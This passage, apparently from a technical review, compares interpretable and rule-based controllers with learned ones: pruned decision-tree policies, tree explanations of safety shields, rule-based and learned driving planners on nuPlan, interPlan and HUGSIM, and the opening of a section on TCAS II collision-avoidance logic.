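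Trees built from a network's decisions tend to grow as large as the size limit allows. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves (final decisions) and then tried to make the trees smaller. The table compares some of the unpruned trees with their networks.

| Task | Inputs | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
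| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees keep their networks' scores on the smaller tasks but lose about half on the two robots with 17 inputs. Even so, the HalfCheetah tree scored higher than VIPER's tree, which kept 96% of its network's reward. VIPER's network was much weaker, so a high percentage can mean that the network was easy to match.

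Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node and removes the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and restores the removed nodes if the average reward has dropped too far. They prefer this to pruning by structure alone because some seldom-used nodes are essential.

In the version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the average score fell and rose as the tree was pruned. The full tree, with 1,024 leaves, averaged 237. The average dropped to 164 at 126 leaves, then rose to 206 at 32 leaves, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. Removing one more leaf lowered the average to 168 and increased the spread between landings from 91 to 157.

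A more serious weakness for safety-relevant tasks is that this way of pruning can remove branches that handle rare emergencies. Suppose one branch handles an engine failure that happens once in 10,000 flights. A test of 100 flights will probably include no such failure, so the branch looks unused and cutting it doesn't lower the measured reward. To keep it, an engineer would have to add such failures to the test flights or exempt the branch from pruning.

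### Rules for continuous actions

An ordinary decision tree is poorly suited to describing smooth movement because each leaf gives one fixed action. A tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations of torques. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a linear formula in each leaf and lets each branch test a weighted sum of inputs. The method then merges neighbouring regions that one formula can describe about as well as two.

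For MountainCar with continuous acceleration, where a car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley, it found two rules. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is position and v is speed, both rescaled from 0 to 1. Three conditions on position and speed determine which rule applies. This policy performed as well as the original network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that, across nine tasks, their rules performed as well as or better than those of most rival methods and were usually shorter. Cubist, an older rule-learning program, scored higher on HalfCheetah, but its rules were longer and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also found that the rules that most closely matched the network's actions didn't always perform best, since small deviations can add up over a run.

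Readable rules can also reveal faults in the networks. Many of the tasks are symmetrical, so a good rule for one side should also work on the other when mirrored. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues overrode the networks with mirrored rules and improved the reward by up to 4.2% on Swimmer and 2.9% on HalfCheetah.

The evidence that people find these rules easy to understand is weaker. The rules were rated by six language models, with no human readers. The ratings usually favoured the rules over ordinary trees but were evenly split on two tasks. Kohler and colleagues and Ringer and Tokic also used substitutes for human judgement, so these studies show that the policies are small but don't show that an operator could spot a dangerous rule in one.

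### Trees that describe a shield

A designer can leave the network in charge and add a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate shields from a model of how the world responds to each action. The risk of a situation is the probability of an accident within a chosen number of steps if the agent always acts as safely as possible. The risk of an action a in situation s is

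risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. If every action is above the threshold, it permits only the least risky one.

One of their test environments is a frozen lake with holes, where ε is 0.075. Suppose a step has a 95% chance of reaching a tile with a risk of 0.01 and a 5% chance of sliding into a hole. The step's risk is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595, which is below ε, so the shield permits it. If the tile's risk were 0.03, the total would be 0.0785 and the shield would block the step.

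A shield is usually a table with an entry for every situation, which makes it far too long to read. Turning it into a tree helps, but the tree tends to be larger than one for an ordinary policy because it has to list every permitted action. Suppose braking is safe in two neighbouring regions, but keeping the same speed is safe in only one of them. A policy tree can assign "brake" to both regions together, while a shield tree has to separate them. With five possible actions, a shield tree may have to distinguish up to 31 sets of permitted actions, compared with five single actions for a policy tree.

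Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three levels. For example, an operator might ask why a car at position 3, with an obstacle at position 7, is not allowed to keep its speed.

1. The first tree sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. This one is critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. A second tree, for this group of critical situations only, shows that braking is the only permitted action because the distance is under 5 metres.
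3. A third diagram shows the consequences of keeping the speed. The car moves to position 5, and from there it hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

The table gives sizes for a simulated motorway and for an aircraft that must stay near the centre line while taxiing. The last column is an average because second-level trees vary in size.

| Task | Table entries | Single tree | First level | Second level |
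|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Rieder and colleagues describe their trees as several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, but most of that reduction comes from representing the shield as a single tree. With three lanes and variable speed, a single tree shrinks 232,216 entries to 555 nodes. The hierarchy then reduces the number of nodes an operator has to read for one decision to about 102, roughly a fifth of the single tree. With three lanes and fixed speed, the hierarchy doesn't reduce that number. Someone who wants to check the whole shield still has to read all the second-level trees.

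The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. The trees explain why an action is forbidden, which may be enough for an accident investigator, but they don't explain why the network chose a particular permitted action.

### Searching for a short program

A computer can also search directly for a readable program. Bastani and colleagues mention an early method of this kind whose programs performed worse than neural networks even on cart-pole. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in a 2025 white paper, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

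Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, no further job can use that memory. AlphaEvolve found a formula of a few lines that scores each machine by comparing the processor capacity and memory a job needs with what the machine has free. Google tested the formula against the rule then in use, first in a simulator and then in its data centres, and reported that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The developers said they preferred it to a policy from deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

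This is a company's account of its own system, but it is a rare case of a short program replacing another rule in large-scale use. The search was complex, but an engineer can read its result without understanding how the language models found it. The task suited a short formula because only four quantities matter. A bad assignment mostly wastes computing capacity, so the case provides little evidence about rare disasters.

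### Few meaningful inputs, or raw images

Some researchers have argued that interpretability need not reduce performance. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Yishay Mansour, Michal Moshkovitz and Cynthia Rudin that a small tree testing weighted sums of its inputs can solve certain mazes optimally, but they reply that calling a policy a tree doesn't establish that people can interpret it. Results from cart-pole, MountainCar and simplified Pong support the first claim for tasks with two to five meaningful inputs. With 17 inputs and six joints to control, a tree either grows to thousands of nodes or scores much lower than a strong network.

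The size of a tree also depends on which inputs the designer gives it. For example, a simple Pong rule moves the paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, with both heights measured in whole numbers from 0 to 99. A tree that receives the difference between the heights needs only one test and two leaves. If it receives the two heights separately and can test only one at a time, it needs at least 199 leaves to follow the rule exactly. Rieder and colleagues similarly kept their trees for the frozen lake small by supplying the distance to the nearest hole as an input. They leave finding such inputs automatically to future work.

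Raw images make the problem much harder. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and testing one pixel shows only whether something bright is there. A tree would need separate branches for the ball's possible positions before it could compare the ball with the paddle. VIPER's Pong tree avoided this because it received positions and speeds already extracted from the image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent work on interpretable policies often assumes a neural network that finds the objects first.

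Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the world in terms of positions and speeds anyway. That argument is good for a machine whose instruments measure those quantities directly, but weaker for a car that relies on a network to find pedestrians, because a proof about the braking rule doesn't cover the network.

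## Rule-based and learned planners in driving simulators

The planner of an automated car decides which path to take and how fast to drive. Researchers often test planners in simulators that, instead of camera images, give each one a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything on the road. A bad result therefore can't be due to a detection error, such as missing a pedestrian.

nuPlan, one of the most widely used simulators of this kind, is built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test starts from a recorded situation and lasts 15 seconds. The other cars repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive version and respond to the tested car in the reactive version. Both versions are closed-loop tests, scored from 0 to 100 on a combination of progress, compliance with the speed limit, comfort and time to collision. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces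 the score for that scenario to zero.

### A formula for following the car ahead

The simplest planner in these tests is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 in a study of congested traffic. It calculates the car's acceleration as

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, and a the highest acceleration allowed. The exponent δ is usually 4. The desired gap s\* is usually written as

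s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T the time the driver wants to keep between the cars, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b a comfortable rate of braking.

For example, suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, and the car 18 metres ahead is driving at 7 m/s. The parameters are a = 1 m/s², b = 2.25 m/s², s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds. The desired gap is 2 + 15 + 10 × 3/3 = 27 metres, so the last term of the first formula is (27/18)² = 2.25. The speed term is (10/15)⁴, or about 0.20. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.20 − 2.25, or about −1.4 m/s², which is moderate braking. The table gives results for other situations.

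| Car ahead | Desired gap | Actual gap | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +0.8 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 17 m | 18 m | −0.1 m/s² |
| 7 m/s | 27 m | 18 m | −1.4 m/s² |
| 7 m/s | 27 m | 9 m | −8.2 m/s² |

Anyone can check these figures with a calculator, but the formula only controls speed. To steer, nuPlan's version searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and follows their centerlines. It never changes lanes to overtake, and it doesn't account for a car in the next lane that is about to merge.

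### Running the formula fifteen times

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that a car with a single target speed drove too aggressively in some situations and made too little progress in others. Their planner, PDM-Closed, therefore tries several speeds and compares the results.

1. Search the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and take their centreline.
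2. Assume that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. Apply the Intelligent Driver Model with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along three lines: the centreline and a line one metre to either side of it. This gives 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
4. Simulate how the car would really move under each proposal, since its controls never follow a plan exactly.
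5. Score each simulated drive for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.
6. Carry out the proposal with the highest score, or brake hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as a weighted average of several measures, multiplied by penalties for colliding, leaving the road and making too little progress. If a parked van sticks out into the lane, driving down the centreline at full speed would score 0.95 on the weighted average but zero in total, because the car hits the van. Stopping behind the van also scores zero, for lack of progress. Passing one metre to the left at 60% of the speed limit scores 0.85 with no penalty, so PDM-Closed chooses it.

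PDM-Closed is inspectable, since an engineer can find out afterwards why it rejected each of the other 14 proposals. But it is no longer a simple rule, because each decision requires 15 simulations of 40 time steps and nobody could predict the choice without running them.

### Two opposite rankings

Dauner and colleagues compared the planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types. They also gave each planner an open-loop score, which measures how closely its plan for the next eight seconds matches what the human driver did.

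| Planner | Reactive | Non-reactive | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |

A formula from 2000 outperformed the best learned planner in the comparison, which PDM-Closed beat by 20 points. Most researchers working on learned planners had justified their work by claiming that rules generalise badly, but much of that work had not included a rule-based planner for comparison. Several components contributed to PDM-Closed's advantage over the plain formula. Its reactive score dropped from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the different speeds and to 86 without the forecasts.

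The open-loop ranking is almost the reverse. PDM-Open, a small neural network, came first although its only inputs are the centreline and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other road users, so it can't brake in response to a pedestrian. A high open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a planner is safe.

One reason for the reversal is that several plans can be equally safe, but only one matches the recording. In an example from Dauner and colleagues, the Intelligent Driver Model picks a different lane from the human driver but stays safely on the road, so it gets a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop score. PDM-Open picks the human's lane, but in the closed loop its small errors add up and it leaves the road.

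Changes to a single planner can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues cut the maximum acceleration in the Intelligent Driver Model from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its reactive score fell from 77 to 54. When they added the car's past motion to a version of PDM-Open without the centreline, the open-loop score rose by three points and the reactive score fell by 13. Past motion predicts well what a human driver will do next, but a planner that relies on it may continue its own mistakes.

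The 2023 nuPlan competition ranked 25 teams by the average of all three scores. Dauner and colleagues won with a hybrid that keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a neural network to correct the rest. In a later version, the correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not affect the driving, because nuPlan's controls use only the first two seconds of the plan. When the network corrected the whole plan, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

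### Did the test favour PDM-Closed?

PDM-Closed chooses its plans by nearly the same measure that nuPlan uses to grade them, an advantage that Dauner and colleagues acknowledge and that imitation-trained planners lack. This can't explain why the Intelligent Driver Model beat the learned planners, because it doesn't score its plans at all.

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested a standard method that generates many smooth curves around the centreline and picks the collision-free curve that ranks best on his own criteria. On the same 1,118 scenarios, it scored 90.4 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Look did, however, use the official nuPlan score to tune the weights of his criteria on 84 training scenarios. A planner therefore seems able to score highly without criteria that closely resemble the grading formula, but no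 planner in this comparison is entirely independent of that formula.

The simulated controls also put learned planners at an unfair disadvantage. Planners produce a path, and nuPlan's controller then steers the car along it with some error. PDM-Closed simulates this error before choosing a path, while most learned planners were trained on human paths that don't include it. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the controller with a more accurate one, their learned planner's score rose from 78.4 to 82.5, a gain equal to a sizeable part of its deficit against PDM-Closed, but by no means all of it.

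The most serious objection is that the other cars in nuPlan's reactive tests follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from which PDM-Closed was built. These cars keep to the middle of their lanes and respond only to what is directly ahead of them. At a junction they may drive straight into the tested car's path, where a human driver would slow down or steer slightly aside.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced this traffic with a learned model. The model controls the cars most likely to interact with the tested car, judged by their distance, relative speed and direction, while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. With the learned model, the distribution of times to collision was much closer to that of real traffic than it was with the Intelligent Driver Model. Peng and colleagues then tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set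 of scenarios and a hard set.

| Planner | Hard, formula traffic | Hard, learned traffic | Random, formula traffic | Random, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 62.3 | 57.5 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 52.4 | 51.1 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
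| Replay of the human's drive | 68.8 | 85.9 | 75.9 | 94.3 |

The objection is partly right. On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed scores eight points lower in learned traffic and falls behind both PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner. It fails outright, for instance by causing a collision, in 19% of these scenarios, compared with 16% for Diffusion-Planner. On the random scenarios, it loses only one point and stays ahead of all the purely learned planners, though its lead over Diffusion-Planner shrinks from eight points to two.

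The last row of the table suggests that the old traffic was unrealistic. The drive a human actually completed scores only 76 on random scenarios when the other cars follow the formula. Its score of 94 in learned traffic is less impressive than it looks, because most of the other cars there repeat exactly the movements the human was responding to.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the change in the ranking. Researchers assembled the hard set from scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly, so it is a poor sample for comparing PDM-Closed with other planners. The traffic model and Diffusion-Planner are also both diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into a set of movements, and a planner may do better among cars that move as its own model would predict. But PlanTF, a different type of network, gained even more, so this similarity can't be the whole explanation. RasterModel,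 another learned planner, scored slightly lower with learned traffic.

### Construction zones, accidents and lane changes

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its score of over 90 suggests that nuPlan's standard scenarios seldom require lane changes. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined the 51 standard scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Simulation errors caused 20 of these low scores, for example because the car started off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. Another eight scenarios involved unrealistically dangerous driving by other cars, such as running a red light. Only ten involved pedestrians or merging traffic.

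They therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenarios, ten of each type. Some scenarios have traffic cones, crashed cars or buses on the road. In others, pedestrians step out as the car approaches, or a new destination requires the car to change lanes. None of the planners had trained on such scenarios. The table includes a version of the Intelligent Driver Model with an added rule for changing lanes, and DTPP, one of the two best learned planners.

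| Scenario | Driver model | With lane changes | PDM-Closed | DTPP (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 66 | 66 | 48 | 44 |
| Edging past a parked car | 0 | 0 | 74 | 10 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 61 | 71 | 62 | 40 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 21 | 62 | 36 |
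| Lane change, dense traffic | 61 | 70 | 62 | 34 |
| All 80 scenarios | 31 | 31 | 42 | 25 |

With ten scenarios per type, one success or failure can change a score by up to ten points, so small differences within a row aren't meaningful. The zeros are more informative. A planner gets no points if it stops behind two crashed cars and waits for them to drive on, and nearly all the planners did this or something worse.

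The scores for lane changes are misleading. PDM-Closed scored 62 without ever reaching the correct lane, because driving smoothly in the wrong lane still earns points. The driver model with lane changes reached the correct lane in 52% of these scenarios but avoided collisions in only 80%, while PDM-Closed avoided collisions in all of them. Someone who cares mainly about safety might therefore prefer PDM-Closed, even if it misses turns.

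The plain formula did better than PDM-Closed in the pedestrian scenarios. In one scenario, PDM-Closed steered around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping. The sideways offsets that help it pass a parked car also let it steer around an obstacle instead of braking.

Hallgarten and colleagues also tried language models. Models that had to produce the path themselves scored between 16 and 22. Llama-7B, a small model, scored 53 when it only chose among manoeuvres such as "merge left" or "stop and wait" and PDM-Closed carried them out. A larger Llama model scored 48, and GPT-3.5 scored 40, less than PDM-Closed alone. These language models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

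### Are rules at fault, or one set of rules?

Ghosh and colleagues suspected that PDM-Closed failed because of specific design choices. It searches the map for its centreline only at the start of a scenario, and a note in its published code marks this as unfinished. If something blocks that line, all 15 proposals may be useless. Their planner, RAD, makes five changes.

1. It searches for a route again at every time step.
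2. It adds proposals along neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic.
3. It gives credit for ending up closer to the destination.
4. It reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or off the road when the way ahead is blocked.
5. It adds typical manoeuvres, such as swerves, which a program extracted from recordings of human drivers.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan, 30 points more than PDM-Closed. On nuPlan's hard scenarios with formula-driven traffic, RAD scored 80.5 and PDM-Closed scored 75.2. The two were about equal on the standard scenarios. Most of PDM-Closed's failures on interPlan therefore came from its particular design rather than from using rules.

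The result is less clearly a victory for hand-written rules. RAD's fifth change adds manoeuvres taken from data, though hand-written scoring still selects among them. Ghosh and colleagues also knew which scenarios had defeated PDM-Closed before they designed RAD, and blocked lanes were prominent among them. They tuned their changes on other scenarios of the same kinds. InterPlan was meant to test how planners cope with kinds of obstacle their designers hadn't thought of, and this remains unknown for RAD. They also did not test RAD in learned traffic, where PDM-Closed lost most.

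Changes 2 and 4 make the planner more capable by letting it drive towards oncoming traffic. That may be right when a crashed car blocks the lane, but it makes the planner depend on correctly detecting that the lane is blocked. With a simpler rule, an engineer could promise that the car never enters the oncoming lane on purpose.

### Learned planners catch up

By 2025, learned planners had closed most of the gap with rule-based planners on nuPlan's standard scenarios. The table combines results on the same 1,118 scenarios from Look, Ghosh and colleagues and from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

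| Planner | How it works | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Planner | Imitates human drivers | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | – | 93.8 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| RAD | Rules and recorded manoeuvres | – | 92.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner with refinement | Learned, then rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Mosaic | Learned and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 |

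In reactive traffic, the two planners trained by reinforcement learning score far higher than the one that imitates people. GIGAFLOW learned by driving among copies of itself in a simulator and used no recordings from nuPlan. Reinforcement learning trains planners in a closed loop, so their mistakes affect the situations they face next. The poor results of learned planners in 2023 may therefore be due more to imitation than to learning in general. However, GIGAFLOW's developers have not released it, so other researchers can't test it in learned traffic or on interPlan.

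Hybrid planners have the highest scores. Mosaic runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rules of its own. At each time step, a rule rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds if all other road users kept their speed and direction. If both plans pass, the car follows the one that a hand-written formula scores higher. If both fail, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

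Le Large and colleagues measured what each part contributes in reactive traffic.

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the check | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\* with the check | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
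| Both planners with the check | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The checking rule and the harder braking reduce collisions, and adding a second planner doesn't reduce them further. Both original planners already had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked half as hard. Extending it to all speeds prevented about a third of either planner's collisions. Most of the safety gain in this system, which includes a neural network, therefore comes from a short, readable rule. The second planner improves the overall score because when one plan fails the check, the other usually passes. The car needed the emergency brake in only 0.12% of time steps.

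These numbers are small, and Le Large and colleagues consider 10 of the remaining 16 collisions unavoidable for any planner. In some of those 10, the car started too close to an obstacle, and in others it hit a "ghost" object that the original sensors had recorded by mistake. Of the other six, four were due to limits of the simple forecasts and noise in the recorded objects, and in two the simulator assigned fault to the wrong car. The count covers only at-fault collisions, so it may leave out cases where the tested car brakes hard and the car behind runs into it.

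On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54, ten points more than FlowDrive\* and 12 or 13 more than PDM-Closed. It scored 30 in the accident scenarios, where each of its two planners scores zero alone, because switching between them at the right moments can get the car past an obstacle that stops either one. RAD scored much higher than Mosaic overall, at 72. Ghosh and colleagues also combined RAD with LAD, a learned planner based on a language model. The pair scored 74 and LAD alone scored 40, so nearly all of the combined performance came from RAD.

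### Textbook planners with learned perception

All these planners received exact information about their surroundings, which no real car has. A hand-written planner might be more sensitive to errors in this information than a learned one trained on similar errors. Look tested this with UniAD, a system of neural networks that detects road users in camera images, maps the road, predicts how others will move and plans the car's path. He replaced the learned planner with hand-written ones and kept the rest of the system.

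Look built sixteen planners by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of driving along it. The simplest path follows the road and ignores obstacles. The other three methods search for a way around stationary objects. A\* searches a grid of squares half a metre wide, hybrid A\* searches along arcs that a car can drive, and RRT\* grows a tree of random points. The methods for driving along the path are the following.

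- The lattice method generates many smooth curves and picks the cheapest one without a collision.
- Optimisation starts from several rough plans and adjusts the steering and speed to reduce the cost.
- The s–t search keeps to the path and chooses only the speed, avoiding the places where another car is expected at that moment.
- The dynamic window method compares arcs that the car can reach within half a second and rejects any on which it could no longer stop in time.

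Engineers have used such methods for decades and can inspect every step. The methods compare many possible movements, so they are not simple rules in the sense that take-the-best is.

With exact information, the best of these planners, the lattice method on the mapped route, scored 79.3 on nuPlan's hard scenarios in reactive traffic, ahead of both PDM-Closed and its hybrid version. Look reports 76.1 for PDM-Closed on this test in his abstract but 75.2 in his table, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' figure. They report 76.07 for the hybrid version, which may be the source of the number in Look's abstract.

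The main test used HUGSIM, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into realistic camera images and adds cars to them. It has 436 scenarios. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort. A run ends at the first collision. All the planners received the same perception output from UniAD and no detailed map. Look copied the planners' settings from another data set without tuning them for HUGSIM.

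UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven lower.

| Path | Lattice | Optimisation | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the road | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. Picking the best of sixteen results exaggerates its lead a little, but the two highest scores are both about nine points above UniAD's, with a standard error of 1.4. A typical textbook planner was only slightly better than the learned one. The s–t search did worst because it barely accelerated from the starting speed of 1 m/s and covered little of the route.

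The gain of the best planner, hybrid A\* with optimisation, depended on what the added car did.

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Difference (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Comes towards the vehicle | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses its path | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
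| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner's path search treats a detected stationary car as an obstacle and goes around it. For an oncoming car, its optimisation step compares the two cars' expected positions at each moment and makes room or waits. Both steps work only if the forecast is roughly right. UniAD doesn't predict that a car will turn towards the vehicle, so checking a plan against its forecasts doesn't help when one does. In the textbook planner's worst cases, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived.

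The textbook planner starts more slowly, which could make it safer even if it plans no better. To test this, Look compared the two planners' speeds over the first four seconds. The textbook planner's gain was 4.0 points in scenarios where it was much slower and 14.6 points where the speeds were similar, so slower starts alone don't explain the gain.

Using the same perception for both planners also helps identify the cause of a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so the information needed to avoid the crash was available and the learned planner failed to use it. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look didn't repeat these runs with the cars' true positions, so he can't say how many of the crashes were due to perception.

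HUGSIM's scoring may make the winning planner look better than it is, because it does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which is often necessary to get around a standing car. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, the same planner scored 81.6 on the standard non-reactive scenarios, well below the lattice method's 90.0. Look explains that paths found by search cut corners through the oncoming lane. No single textbook planner was best in every test, so an engineer choosing one would have to know which test resembles the real task.

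UniAD is also a fairly weak baseline by now. WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, three points more than the best textbook planner. The textbook planner scored higher on the second-hardest of the four difficulty levels (34.8 against 30.6), lower on the two easier ones and about the same on the hardest. Since WA-JEPA uses different perception, the comparison doesn't show which planner is better. Look could test this by connecting the textbook planners to a stronger model's perception, if that model provides detected objects and forecasts that the planners can use.

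### What simulators leave out

The standard nuPlan test covers less than five hours of driving (1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds). That is enough to find common faults but not to estimate how often a planner would seriously injure someone. A two-point difference in score may reflect comfort or progress as much as danger, so Le Large and colleagues' collision counts are more useful for judging safety.

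The simulation of other road users is a further weakness. In the non-reactive version, if the tested car drives more slowly than the human did, a car behind will run into it. Dauner and colleagues consider this traffic far too aggressive and the reactive traffic far too passive. When the tested car gets ahead of the recording, objects can appear abruptly in front of it. Pedestrians always repeat their recorded movements. HUGSIM adds only cars, so it can't test how a planner responds to an added cyclist or a child running into the road.

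Less evidence comes from real roads than from simulators. Dauner and colleagues write that deploying rule-based planners on real roads remains a significant challenge, and they cite three demonstrations of learned planners there. One of the three, DriveIRL, was a hybrid because it used a rule-based safety filter. PDM-Closed needs a detailed map and precise perception, which a car may not have.

Hand-written planners have also driven real cars. Dauner and colleagues' list of rule-based systems includes Stanley, which won a driverless desert race in 2005, and Boss, which competed in an urban race in 2007. Both drove on courses closed to ordinary traffic.

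These demonstrations show that planners of both kinds can control a car, but not which kind has fewer accidents. To find out, someone would have to run both in the same type of car on the same roads, with the same perception system and the same rules for when a human takes over. Both would have to drive long distances, because serious crashes are rare.

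## Aircraft collision avoidance by hand-written logic and by a computed policy

Aviation allows a nearly fair comparison of the two approaches, which road driving does not. Large airliners carry TCAS II, a hand-written system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, gives the same kinds of instruction to the same pilots, so its developers could run both systems on the same encounters.

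Both systems are a last resort for when air traffic control has failed, and they mostly act in the final minute before a possible collision. They issue traffic advisories, which tell the pilots to look for another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them what vertical speed to fly or avoid.

### How TCAS II picks an advisory

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains the logic in *Introduction to TCAS II version 7.1* (2011). TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and gets their distance and altitude from the replies. It then estimates the time to the closest approach, called tau:

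range tau = distance / closing speed

vertical tau = altitude difference / vertical closing speed

TCAS issues an advisory only when both times fall below a threshold. Two aircraft that approach each other slowly can get very close while tau is still long, so TCAS also uses fixed limits on distance and altitude difference for those cases. The thresholds depend on altitude, and between 5,000 and 10,000 feet they are as follows:

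| | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 40 s | 25 s |
| Distance limit | 0.75 nautical miles | 0.55 nautical miles |
| Altitude limit | 850 ft | 600 ft |

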